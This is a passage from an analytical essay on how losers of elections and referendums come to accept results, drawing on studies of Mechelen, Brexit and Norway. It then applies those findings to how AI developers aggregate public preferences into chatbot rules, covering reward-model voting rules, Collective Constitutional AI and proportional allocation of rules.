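Sinclair and colleagues found that both Clinton and Trump voters were less confident in the count if they answered the survey after November 16, 2016, when the first reports appeared that Russians might have attacked state voting systems. Disappointment at losing cannot explain the lower confidence of Trump voters, though people who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer promptly.

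Trust can also rise because something people feared did not happen. Before the 2026 midterms, many Democrats feared that the federal government would seize ballots or send immigration agents to polling places. Thad Kousser, the San Diego center's other director, attributes part of the 38-point rise in Democrats' trust to the fact that neither happened. Some of the rise was therefore probably a reasonable response to events rather than an effect of winning. Independents' trust also rose, by 23 points, although they had no party that could win.

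Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff was proven to have been rigged. After mass protests known as the Orange Revolution, the Supreme Court ordered a new vote, which the opposition candidate won. *Does fraud trump partisanship?* compares surveys from before and after these events. Ukrainians' confidence in elections rose overall, but the two sides' supporters still differed widely on the quality of the election. The new vote gave the opposition both a fairer count and a victory, so its supporters' greater trust could have come from either.

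## How losers react to referendums

People who lose a fair referendum usually have no date for another, whereas a party that loses an election knows roughly when it can try again and often has seats in parliament until then. A referendum also typically offers only two options, and those who backed the losing one get no share of the decision. Norwegians who wanted to join what is now the European Union (EU) lost a referendum in 1972, waited 22 years for the next one and lost that too. In terms of the compliance model, such losers have little chance of winning later and little influence over the issue in the meantime, although their parties may do well on other matters.

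The losers also come from several parties. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, no single party leader could concede on behalf of all Remainers. The Conservative government had sent every household a leaflet before the vote that recommended Remain and promised to carry out the result. A Conservative who voted Remain had won the 2015 election and lost a year later, but the usual rule, based on whose party governs, would count this person as a winner both times. *Divided by the Vote*, by Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, therefore studied hostility between people who had come to think of themselves as Leavers and Remainers, rather than between supporters of different parties.

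### A vote on traffic in Mechelen

Supporters of direct democracy expect a referendum to reassure even the losers, because they had a say in a fair procedure. *The Winner Takes It All* (Marien and Kern, 2017) tested this in the Belgian city of Mechelen. The city wanted to reduce through traffic in one neighborhood, but some residents feared its plan would make their own journeys harder. The city let opponents draft an alternative, which was closer to the existing arrangements, and promised to carry out whichever plan won. In April 2015, about 26% of eligible residents voted, and 63% of them chose the alternative.

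Marien and Kern surveyed residents before and after the vote, along with residents of a similar neighborhood that had no referendum. In all, 1,049 people answered both times. The table shows how much more attitudes rose in each group than in the neighborhood without a vote:

| Attitude | Winners | Losers | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with local policy (1–5) | +0.34 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
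| Trust in local authorities (0–10) | +0.44 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| How democratically the city is governed (0–10) | +1.18 | +0.11 | +0.12 |

Only the winners' gains are statistically significant. Marien and Kern conclude that the referendum raised support because most voters got what they wanted, and that taking part did not raise support among losers. The evidence for this is weaker for trust, where losers gained more than half as much as winners and the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups' gains differ.

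Losing the referendum does not seem to have made the losers see the city as less democratic. Their rating of how democratically it was governed fell by about 0.4 points, but ratings fell about as much in the neighborhood without a vote. Marien and Kern see this as a reason for optimism about using referendums to settle contested issues. They cite a Swedish study of people who lost a contested decision made by elected representatives, in which the losers' support for the political system fell and stayed lower for a long time.

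Mechelen may have been an easy case, though. A traffic plan matters less to most people than EU membership, and the survey covered only the first three months. Support had also been lower in this neighborhood than in the other one before the vote, perhaps because of the heated argument over the plan, so some of the later rise may have been a return to normal. Research comparing referendums with elections in the same places found that losers' political support fell in half the cases and very rarely rose. The resulting winner–loser gaps were about as large as those after elections and often lasted a long time.

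### Graceful and sore losers after Brexit

Leave won the 2016 referendum with 51.9% of the vote. More than 4.1 million people then signed a petition for a second referendum, under rules requiring a 60% majority and 75% turnout. The government replied that the decision "must be respected."

In *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan used a survey in which 1,514 people were asked in the first days of July 2016 whether the government should accept the result and leave the EU, or reject it and hold a second referendum. Among Leave voters, 93% wanted the government to accept the result. Among Remain voters, 37% did, 53% did not and 10% were undecided. The researchers call the 37% "graceful losers" and all other Remain voters "sore losers." Because of the graceful losers, 65% of respondents favored accepting the result, a much larger majority than had voted to leave.

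Graceful and sore losers differed more from each other in their satisfaction with democracy than losers did from winners. After the referendum, 52% of winners and 45% of losers were satisfied, a gap of 7 points. But 57% of graceful losers were satisfied, more than among winners, compared with only about 37% of sore losers. Satisfaction was therefore more closely related to consent than sceptics of the satisfaction question might expect. It was still a poor guide to whether an individual loser consented, since 27% of graceful losers were dissatisfied and more than a third of sore losers were satisfied.

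Graceful losers were less angry about the result and knew slightly more about the EU. They were also less attached to it, more inclined to think that it decided too many issues, and more likely to have made up their minds in the last week of the campaign. Accepting the result was easy for some of them because they had nearly voted Leave themselves. This fits the policy view of the winner–loser gap. It also means that a country with many unsure voters may accept a referendum result more easily than one where everybody has firm principles.

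The survey question probably exaggerates the number of sore losers. A Remain voter who accepted that Leave had won, but wanted a second vote on the terms of leaving, had no suitable answer to choose. Some respondents may also have known that the referendum was not legally binding, so they could favor a second one without thinking the government had to obey the first. The researchers acknowledge this problem but doubt that it affected many answers.

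### Accepting a result without agreeing with it

A Remain voter who thinks that Britain had to leave because most voters chose to, but still thinks that leaving was a mistake, is showing losers' consent. A Remain voter who now wishes they had voted Leave has changed their mind about the issue and no longer has anything to consent to. Suppose that 40 of 100 Remain voters accept the result at first, and that 10 of the other 60 later decide that leaving was right. The number who say in a survey that they accept the result may then rise to 50, even though losers' consent has not increased.

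In *Losers' consent and emotions in the aftermath of the Brexit referendum*, Tilley and Hobolt asked people whether the decision to leave had been based on a fair democratic process, regardless of whether they thought the decision was right or wrong. Their experiment excluded Remain voters who had since come to favor leaving. In their surveys from July 2020, four years after the vote, 66% of Remain voters still thought the process was unfair. The figure was 85% among those who were very angry about Brexit and 43% among those who were less angry.

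Anger was also related to suspicion after the 2019 general election. Among Labour voters, 59% of those who were very angry about having a Conservative government thought the election had been unfair, compared with 17% of those who were less angry. These figures do not show whether the anger or the suspicion came first, because people who believe that the other side cheated have good reason to be angry.

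Tilley and Hobolt asked a random half of their participants to write about things that made them angry, and the other half about things that made them happy. The topics did not have to be political. Remain voters in the anger group were 11 percentage points more likely to call the referendum unfair than those in the happiness group. Among Labour voters asked about the 2019 election, the difference was 6 points and not statistically significant.

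A few minutes of anger about something unrelated can make losers more suspicious of a referendum. The experiment that found this compared angry people with happy people and had no neutral group, so part of the difference could come from happiness making people more forgiving. Moods caused by sport and film had no such effect on satisfaction with democracy, perhaps because opinions of one disputed vote are easier to change than opinions of democracy in general. Suspicion also does not necessarily lead people to abandon democratic rules. The American experiments in *Angry losers?* made people angrier about a defeat without making them more willing to break democratic norms.

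Van der Eijk and Rose (2021), in *Winner–loser effects in contentious constitutional referenda*, used a panel of more than 13,000 people to compare how winners' and losers' opinions of the Brexit referendum's fairness changed. The winner–loser effect was much larger than any found for general elections, and it grew over time. In early 2022, more than half of Remain voters still thought that the process had been unfair. Losers of an election can turn their attention to the next one, but Remain voters saw years of negotiations and new laws that carried out the decision they had opposed.

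### Turnout, margin and the status quo

The Brexit petitioners wanted a higher turnout and a larger majority before the government acted. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took the opposite view after narrowly winning Turkey's 2017 constitutional referendum, saying, "It doesn’t matter if you win 1-0 or 5-0."

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional legitimacy*, asked Norwegians to imagine a new referendum on joining the EU. They randomly varied the turnout, the size of the majority and which side won, then asked whether the government should follow the result. The share who said yes ranged from nearly everyone to a quarter, depending on the combination (Arnesen 2019, *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*). People who disliked the outcome were much less likely to say yes, whatever the turnout and majority. They also needed a larger majority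 than the winners did to treat the result as a mandate.

Wanting a high turnout need not be an excuse for rejecting defeat. Losers may reasonably wonder whether most citizens, including those who stayed at home, really agree with the winners. How strongly non-voters would have had to favor the losing side to produce a tie depends on both turnout and margin:

non-voters' lead for the losing side = turnout × winning margin ÷ (1 − turnout)

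In the Brexit referendum, turnout was 72% and Leave won by 3.8 points, so Remain would have needed a lead of about 10 points among non-voters to reverse the result (0.72 × 3.8 ÷ 0.28). In Mechelen, the margin was 26 points but turnout was only 26%, so the losing side would have needed a lead of about 9 points. A 55 to 45 split among non-voters in favor of the losing side would have reversed either result. By this standard, Mechelen's result was no more secure than Britain's, despite the much larger margin. If turnout in Britain had been 85% with the same margin, non-voters would have had to split about 61 to 39 for Remain to reverse the result.

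Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Ballot*, extended the experiments to seven European countries. Margin and turnout mattered there too, as did the fear of a false majority, a result that most citizens do not really support. In related experiments with 17,956 people in six countries, described by Arnesen in *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, participants found an unwanted change harder to accept than an unwanted status quo. That may help explain why Mechelen's losers stayed calm, since the winning plan was closer to what they already had. Remain voters, by contrast, lost a membership that had lasted more than 40 years.

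One response is to require a larger majority for major changes. But under the petition's 60% rule, Remain would have won with 48.1% of the vote against Leave's 51.9%. Leave voters would have had a strong complaint of their own, especially if the government had set the threshold after the vote.

### Supporting the votes one expects to win

Werner (2020) argued that some people's support for referendums depends on the outcome they expect. As Foelsch, Dolezal and Heinisch (2024) summarize the argument, citizens favor whichever way of making a decision seems likely to produce the policy they want. Someone who believes that most people share their views on immigration but not on taxes may want a referendum on immigration and prefer to leave tax policy to parliament.

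If so, a defeat should make people less keen on referendums, because it shows them that they were in the minority. Brummel (2020), in *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, found that losers' support for referendums fell in nearly all the cases he studied, and found little evidence that winners' support rose. This is compatible with the stable political support among Mechelen's losers, because people can decide that referendums are a bad way to make decisions without thinking less of the mayor or the council.

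Election losers have more to gain from a referendum than people whose party governs, and in a comparison of several countries they were consistently more supportive of holding referendums. The difference was larger where affective polarization was high, mainly because highly polarized winners were less supportive. Winners' restraint may therefore matter here too, since a government's own voters have to tolerate votes that could overrule it.

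### Losers of elections and losers of referendums

Leemann and Stadelmann-Steffen conclude that direct democracy narrows the gap between people whose party won an election and people whose party lost. The Brexit studies compared people who won or lost the referendum itself, so the findings need not conflict. A referendum can narrow the gap between election winners and losers while creating another between its own winners and losers.

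Suppose that election winners have a satisfaction of 0.60 and election losers 0.50, and that winning a referendum adds 0.10 while losing it changes nothing. The opposition's voters mostly win the referendum:

| Invented data | Won the referendum | Lost the referendum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 election winners | 25 people at 0.70 | 75 people at 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 100 election losers | 75 people at 0.60 | 25 people at 0.50 | 0.575 |
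| Mean | 0.625 | 0.575 | |

The gap between election winners and losers has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, but there is now also a 0.05 gap between referendum winners and losers.

The election gap narrows in this example only because opposition voters win the referendum more often than government voters. If half of each group had won the referendum, the means would be 0.65 and 0.55, and the gap would still be 0.10. Opposition voters have the best chance of winning where referendums work as a veto on new laws. Frequent referendums could also narrow the gap by taking important decisions away from the government, so that less depends on who wins the election. Losing one vote matters less when another on a different issue is a few months away. Voters who lose a one-off referendum on a question as large as EU membership do not have that compensation.

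Being able to call a referendum may reassure people even when nobody calls one. Marien and Kern note that most studies find higher political support where direct democracy is available, while the evidence on its use is more mixed. Leemann and Stadelmann-Steffen studied availability, whereas the studies of Mechelen and Brexit examined particular votes. This difference is another reason both sets of findings could be right, although no study has yet followed the same people through enough elections and referendums to test the explanation directly.

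*The Winner Takes It All* suggests that frequent referendums could teach losers that they may win next time, but could also lower their support if they keep losing. A driver who loses a vote on traffic may win the next one on schools, but members of a religious minority may lose one vote on banning veils and another on banning mosques.

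## What this suggests when an AI's behavior is set by aggregation

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many people's views and combine them into one set of behaviors. People who wanted something else often don't learn that anyone made a decision, whereas people who lose a referendum at least know the question and the result. Research on elections suggests some ways to treat people who lose decisions about chatbots, although it did not study them.

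### How pooled comparisons become a vote

In the usual method, which doesn't look like voting, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. When raters disagree, this training determines whose preferences prevail. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that it does so in an opaque or flawed way.

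Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify the voting rule involved. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician:

Borda score = share of people who prefer the response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives

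Suppose a chatbot can respond to a political question by declining to answer, presenting both sides, or taking a position, and that 55% of a population rank these options in that order. Another 30% rank presenting both sides first and declining last, and the remaining 15% rank taking a position first and presenting both sides second.

| Response | Preferred to declining | Preferred to both sides | Preferred to taking a position | Borda score |
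|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Both sides | 45% | – | 85% | 65% |
| Taking a position | 45% | 15% | – | 30% |

Presenting both sides gets the highest score, although a 55% majority would rather the chatbot declined. If developers first replace the raters' answers on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do, declining wins both of its comparisons and comes first. Whether the 55% get the response they prefer therefore depends on a data-preparation step that most of them will never hear about.

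Real reward models cannot give every response an independent score, because they have to generalize to responses nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models can therefore rank a response below one that every rater liked less.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can also train a chatbot to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution, and ask the public to vote on what it contains. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, tried this in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into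 two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The formula protects minorities more than simple majority rule would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Suppose group A makes up two-thirds of participants, and 90% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement. About 77% of all participants support it, yet it scores only 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), below the cutoff of about 0.72. The minority can therefore block a principle, but it can't get one adopted by itself. If everyone in group B but only 40% of group A want a principle, it scores 0.40 and fails.

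Two of the statements that failed were near opposites, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Excluding both did not settle the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model.

Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reported that the process produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's list in all nine categories tested, and the two performed similarly in language and mathematics.

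OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The researchers did not check the final proposals with the participants.

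The main documents from 2026 give the companies the final say. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's own intentions for its model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that staff from across the company approve changes to the Spec, with public feedback as one input.

### Losing without knowing it

The losers are people whose preferred behavior the company does not adopt. They include outvoted participants, raters whose choices had little effect on the final scores, and users who were never asked. Most never see a result. A user who dislikes an answer may take it for a mistake, or assume that everyone else wanted it. People cannot accept or reject a decision they don't know about, so a small number of complaints would be weak evidence of consent.

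Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI measured whether outvoted participants accepted the result. Huang and colleagues argue that low polarization in the votes makes subgroups less likely to reject the principles, and Conitzer and colleagues expect better aggregation methods to broaden support for the system. Both predictions are plausible, but neither group tested them. The people who rated the finished models in the Anthropic experiment came from a separate platform and compared how helpful and harmless the models were.

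Researchers could test acceptance fairly cheaply by telling a random half of the participants which of their preferred rules had lost, then asking everyone whether the process was fair and whether the company has the right to apply its result. They should ask about satisfaction separately, as in election studies.

### Ten rules and three groups

Suppose three groups make up 55%, 30% and 15% of the participants, and each wants a different version of each of ten rules. If people vote on one rule at a time, the largest group wins all ten. A proportional method would give the groups 5.5, 3 and 1.5 rules. Since a rule cannot be split, the largest group would get five or six, the second three and the smallest one or two.

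The D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament, is one way to do this. It gives each rule in turn to the group with the strongest claim:

claim to the next rule = group's percentage ÷ (rules it has already won + 1)

The largest group wins the first rule with a claim of 55, which then falls to 27.5, so the second group wins the next with 30. After ten rounds, the groups have won 6, 3 and 1 rules. Another common method, Sainte-Laguë, divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on. It ends in a tie between the largest and smallest groups for the last rule.

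| Method | Rules for the 55% | Rules for the 30% | Rules for the 15% | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Proportional, 6–3–1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.35 |
| Proportional, 5–3–2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.95 |

The average person gets fewer of the rules they want under either proportional result. The argument for proportionality has to be that leaving 45% of people with nothing is worse than a lower average. This is close to Lijphart's case for consensus democracy, and the same evidence applies, including the mixed record of power-sharing institutions. The ten-rule method also goes further than a proportional election, because in a parliament with the same three groups, the 55% could still win every vote. Dividing up the rules is more like forming a broad coalition.

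Some alternatives to the usual training would not help the smaller groups. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model directly on people's pairwise preferences, without reducing them to a single score. Halpern and colleagues show that it gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare. But when a majority prefers one response to every other, the basic version always chooses that response, so the 55% would again get their way on all ten rules.

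Other researchers aim for proportionality directly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) draws on justified representation, a principle from voting theory that guarantees a share of the outcome to any sufficiently large group that agrees. With ten rules, each tenth of the population would get one, so the three groups would be guaranteed five, three and one, with one left over. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested a method that adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has matched its preferences so far. The method scored highest on fairness and was competitive in matching people's preferences overall, but the test used one small model and data from international opinion surveys.

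Counting rules ignores how much each one matters. The smallest group might happily give up nine rules to win the one it cares about most, but ordinary comparisons don't show this. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two can be enough under certain assumptions.

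Another problem is that people can exaggerate when asked to rate how strongly they feel. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The third person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by answering 0 instead. The median would still be 6, so using it would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

*Position* (2026) raises the more basic objection that fixed limits should come before any attempt to represent people's preferences. If the 15% want a chatbot to help them harass people, they have no claim to even one rule. That seems right, but somebody has to set the limits, and people who disagree with the limits get no proportional share of that decision.

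### What the findings on losers suggest

The Irish experiment suggests that repeated defeats reduce acceptance, and Przeworski's model suggests that losers are more patient if they may win later. A company could give outvoted people that chance by reopening its rules on published dates. OpenAI does revise its Spec, but mostly in response to feedback, problems and new products, so losers don't know when they can try again. Published dates alone would not help the smaller groups, because the same majority could win the next ten rules too. If the D'Hondt count carried over instead, the smallest group would win two of the next ten, or three of 20 in total.

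Losers are more satisfied when the government is close to their views, so a company should know how far its rules are from each group's preferences. An average can hide differences between groups. OpenAI's 80% agreement, for example, could mean 90% among three-quarters of the participants and 50% among the rest. Public input does not guarantee closeness either. On a test based on American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles matched every political group slightly less well than the one trained on the company's list, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Huang and colleagues did not analyze results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, but a company could report results for groups defined by how people voted. Such a report might make some losers less satisfied by showing them that they had lost.

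**Inclusion.** In Mechelen, taking part in the referendum did not clearly raise losers' support for the city, so a company should not expect much goodwill just for asking people's opinions. Letting users keep some control may do more. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot change, from defaults, which they can. If seven of the ten rules were defaults, even the smallest group would have at most three rules it disliked and could not change. But personal settings help only people who know about them, and do nothing for someone who objects to what the chatbot does for other users. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about its higher-level rules, so outvoted users have the least influence over the rules they cannot change themselves.

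Developers could also offer several systems. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to represent many people's preferences with a small number of reward models, and proposes three standards for doing so proportionally. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another. They also suggest a milder option, in which one chatbot lists several representative answers to the same question.

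**Trust in the count.** Losers who doubt the tally need a way to check it. Huang and colleagues released anonymized votes and the code they used to create the constitution, and OpenAI released its participants' responses. But much in the Anthropic experiment depended on the researchers' judgments before and after the vote. They removed or rewrote statements, merged similar ones, and set the cutoff so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as the company's. An audit should cover those decisions too.

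The developer should also check whether the chatbot follows the adopted rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a particular principle. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models comply with its Model Spec. Published tallies may not convince determined skeptics, as the aftermath of the 2020 American election suggests, but they would let outvoted people find real errors.

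### Where the comparison with elections fails

No rival parties compete to run a chatbot, so users have no defeated leader to concede on their behalf or tell them the result was rigged. Few users have spent decades identifying with one side. Much of the hostility that widens the winner–loser gap may therefore be missing. But losers also have no opposition party to press their case and no equivalent of a change of government to wait for.

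Dissatisfied users can often switch to another chatbot, which is much easier than moving to another country. Leaving shows that they disliked the chatbot, but not whether they thought its rules were illegitimate. People cannot easily leave when an employer or a government agency has chosen the system for them, and switching achieves little if competing products have similar rules.

A more serious difference is that the company can overrule the majority, whereas election losers have to accept that other voters outnumbered them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's constitution ranks the company's instructions first, then those of businesses that use Claude, then those of individual users. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, fewer than trusted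 any other institution in the survey. Many participants might accept losing to one another but still deny that the company has any right to choose the rules.

Elections also have a defined electorate, while a chatbot may have users in almost every country. Anthropic's participants were all American. OpenAI's had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A rule could win 55% support worldwide because it is popular in a few large countries, yet be unpopular everywhere else. Counting every country equally would give people in small countries far more influence than people in large ones. Under either method, most users will have had no vote, so they are more like residents who cannot vote than like the losing voters in election studies.
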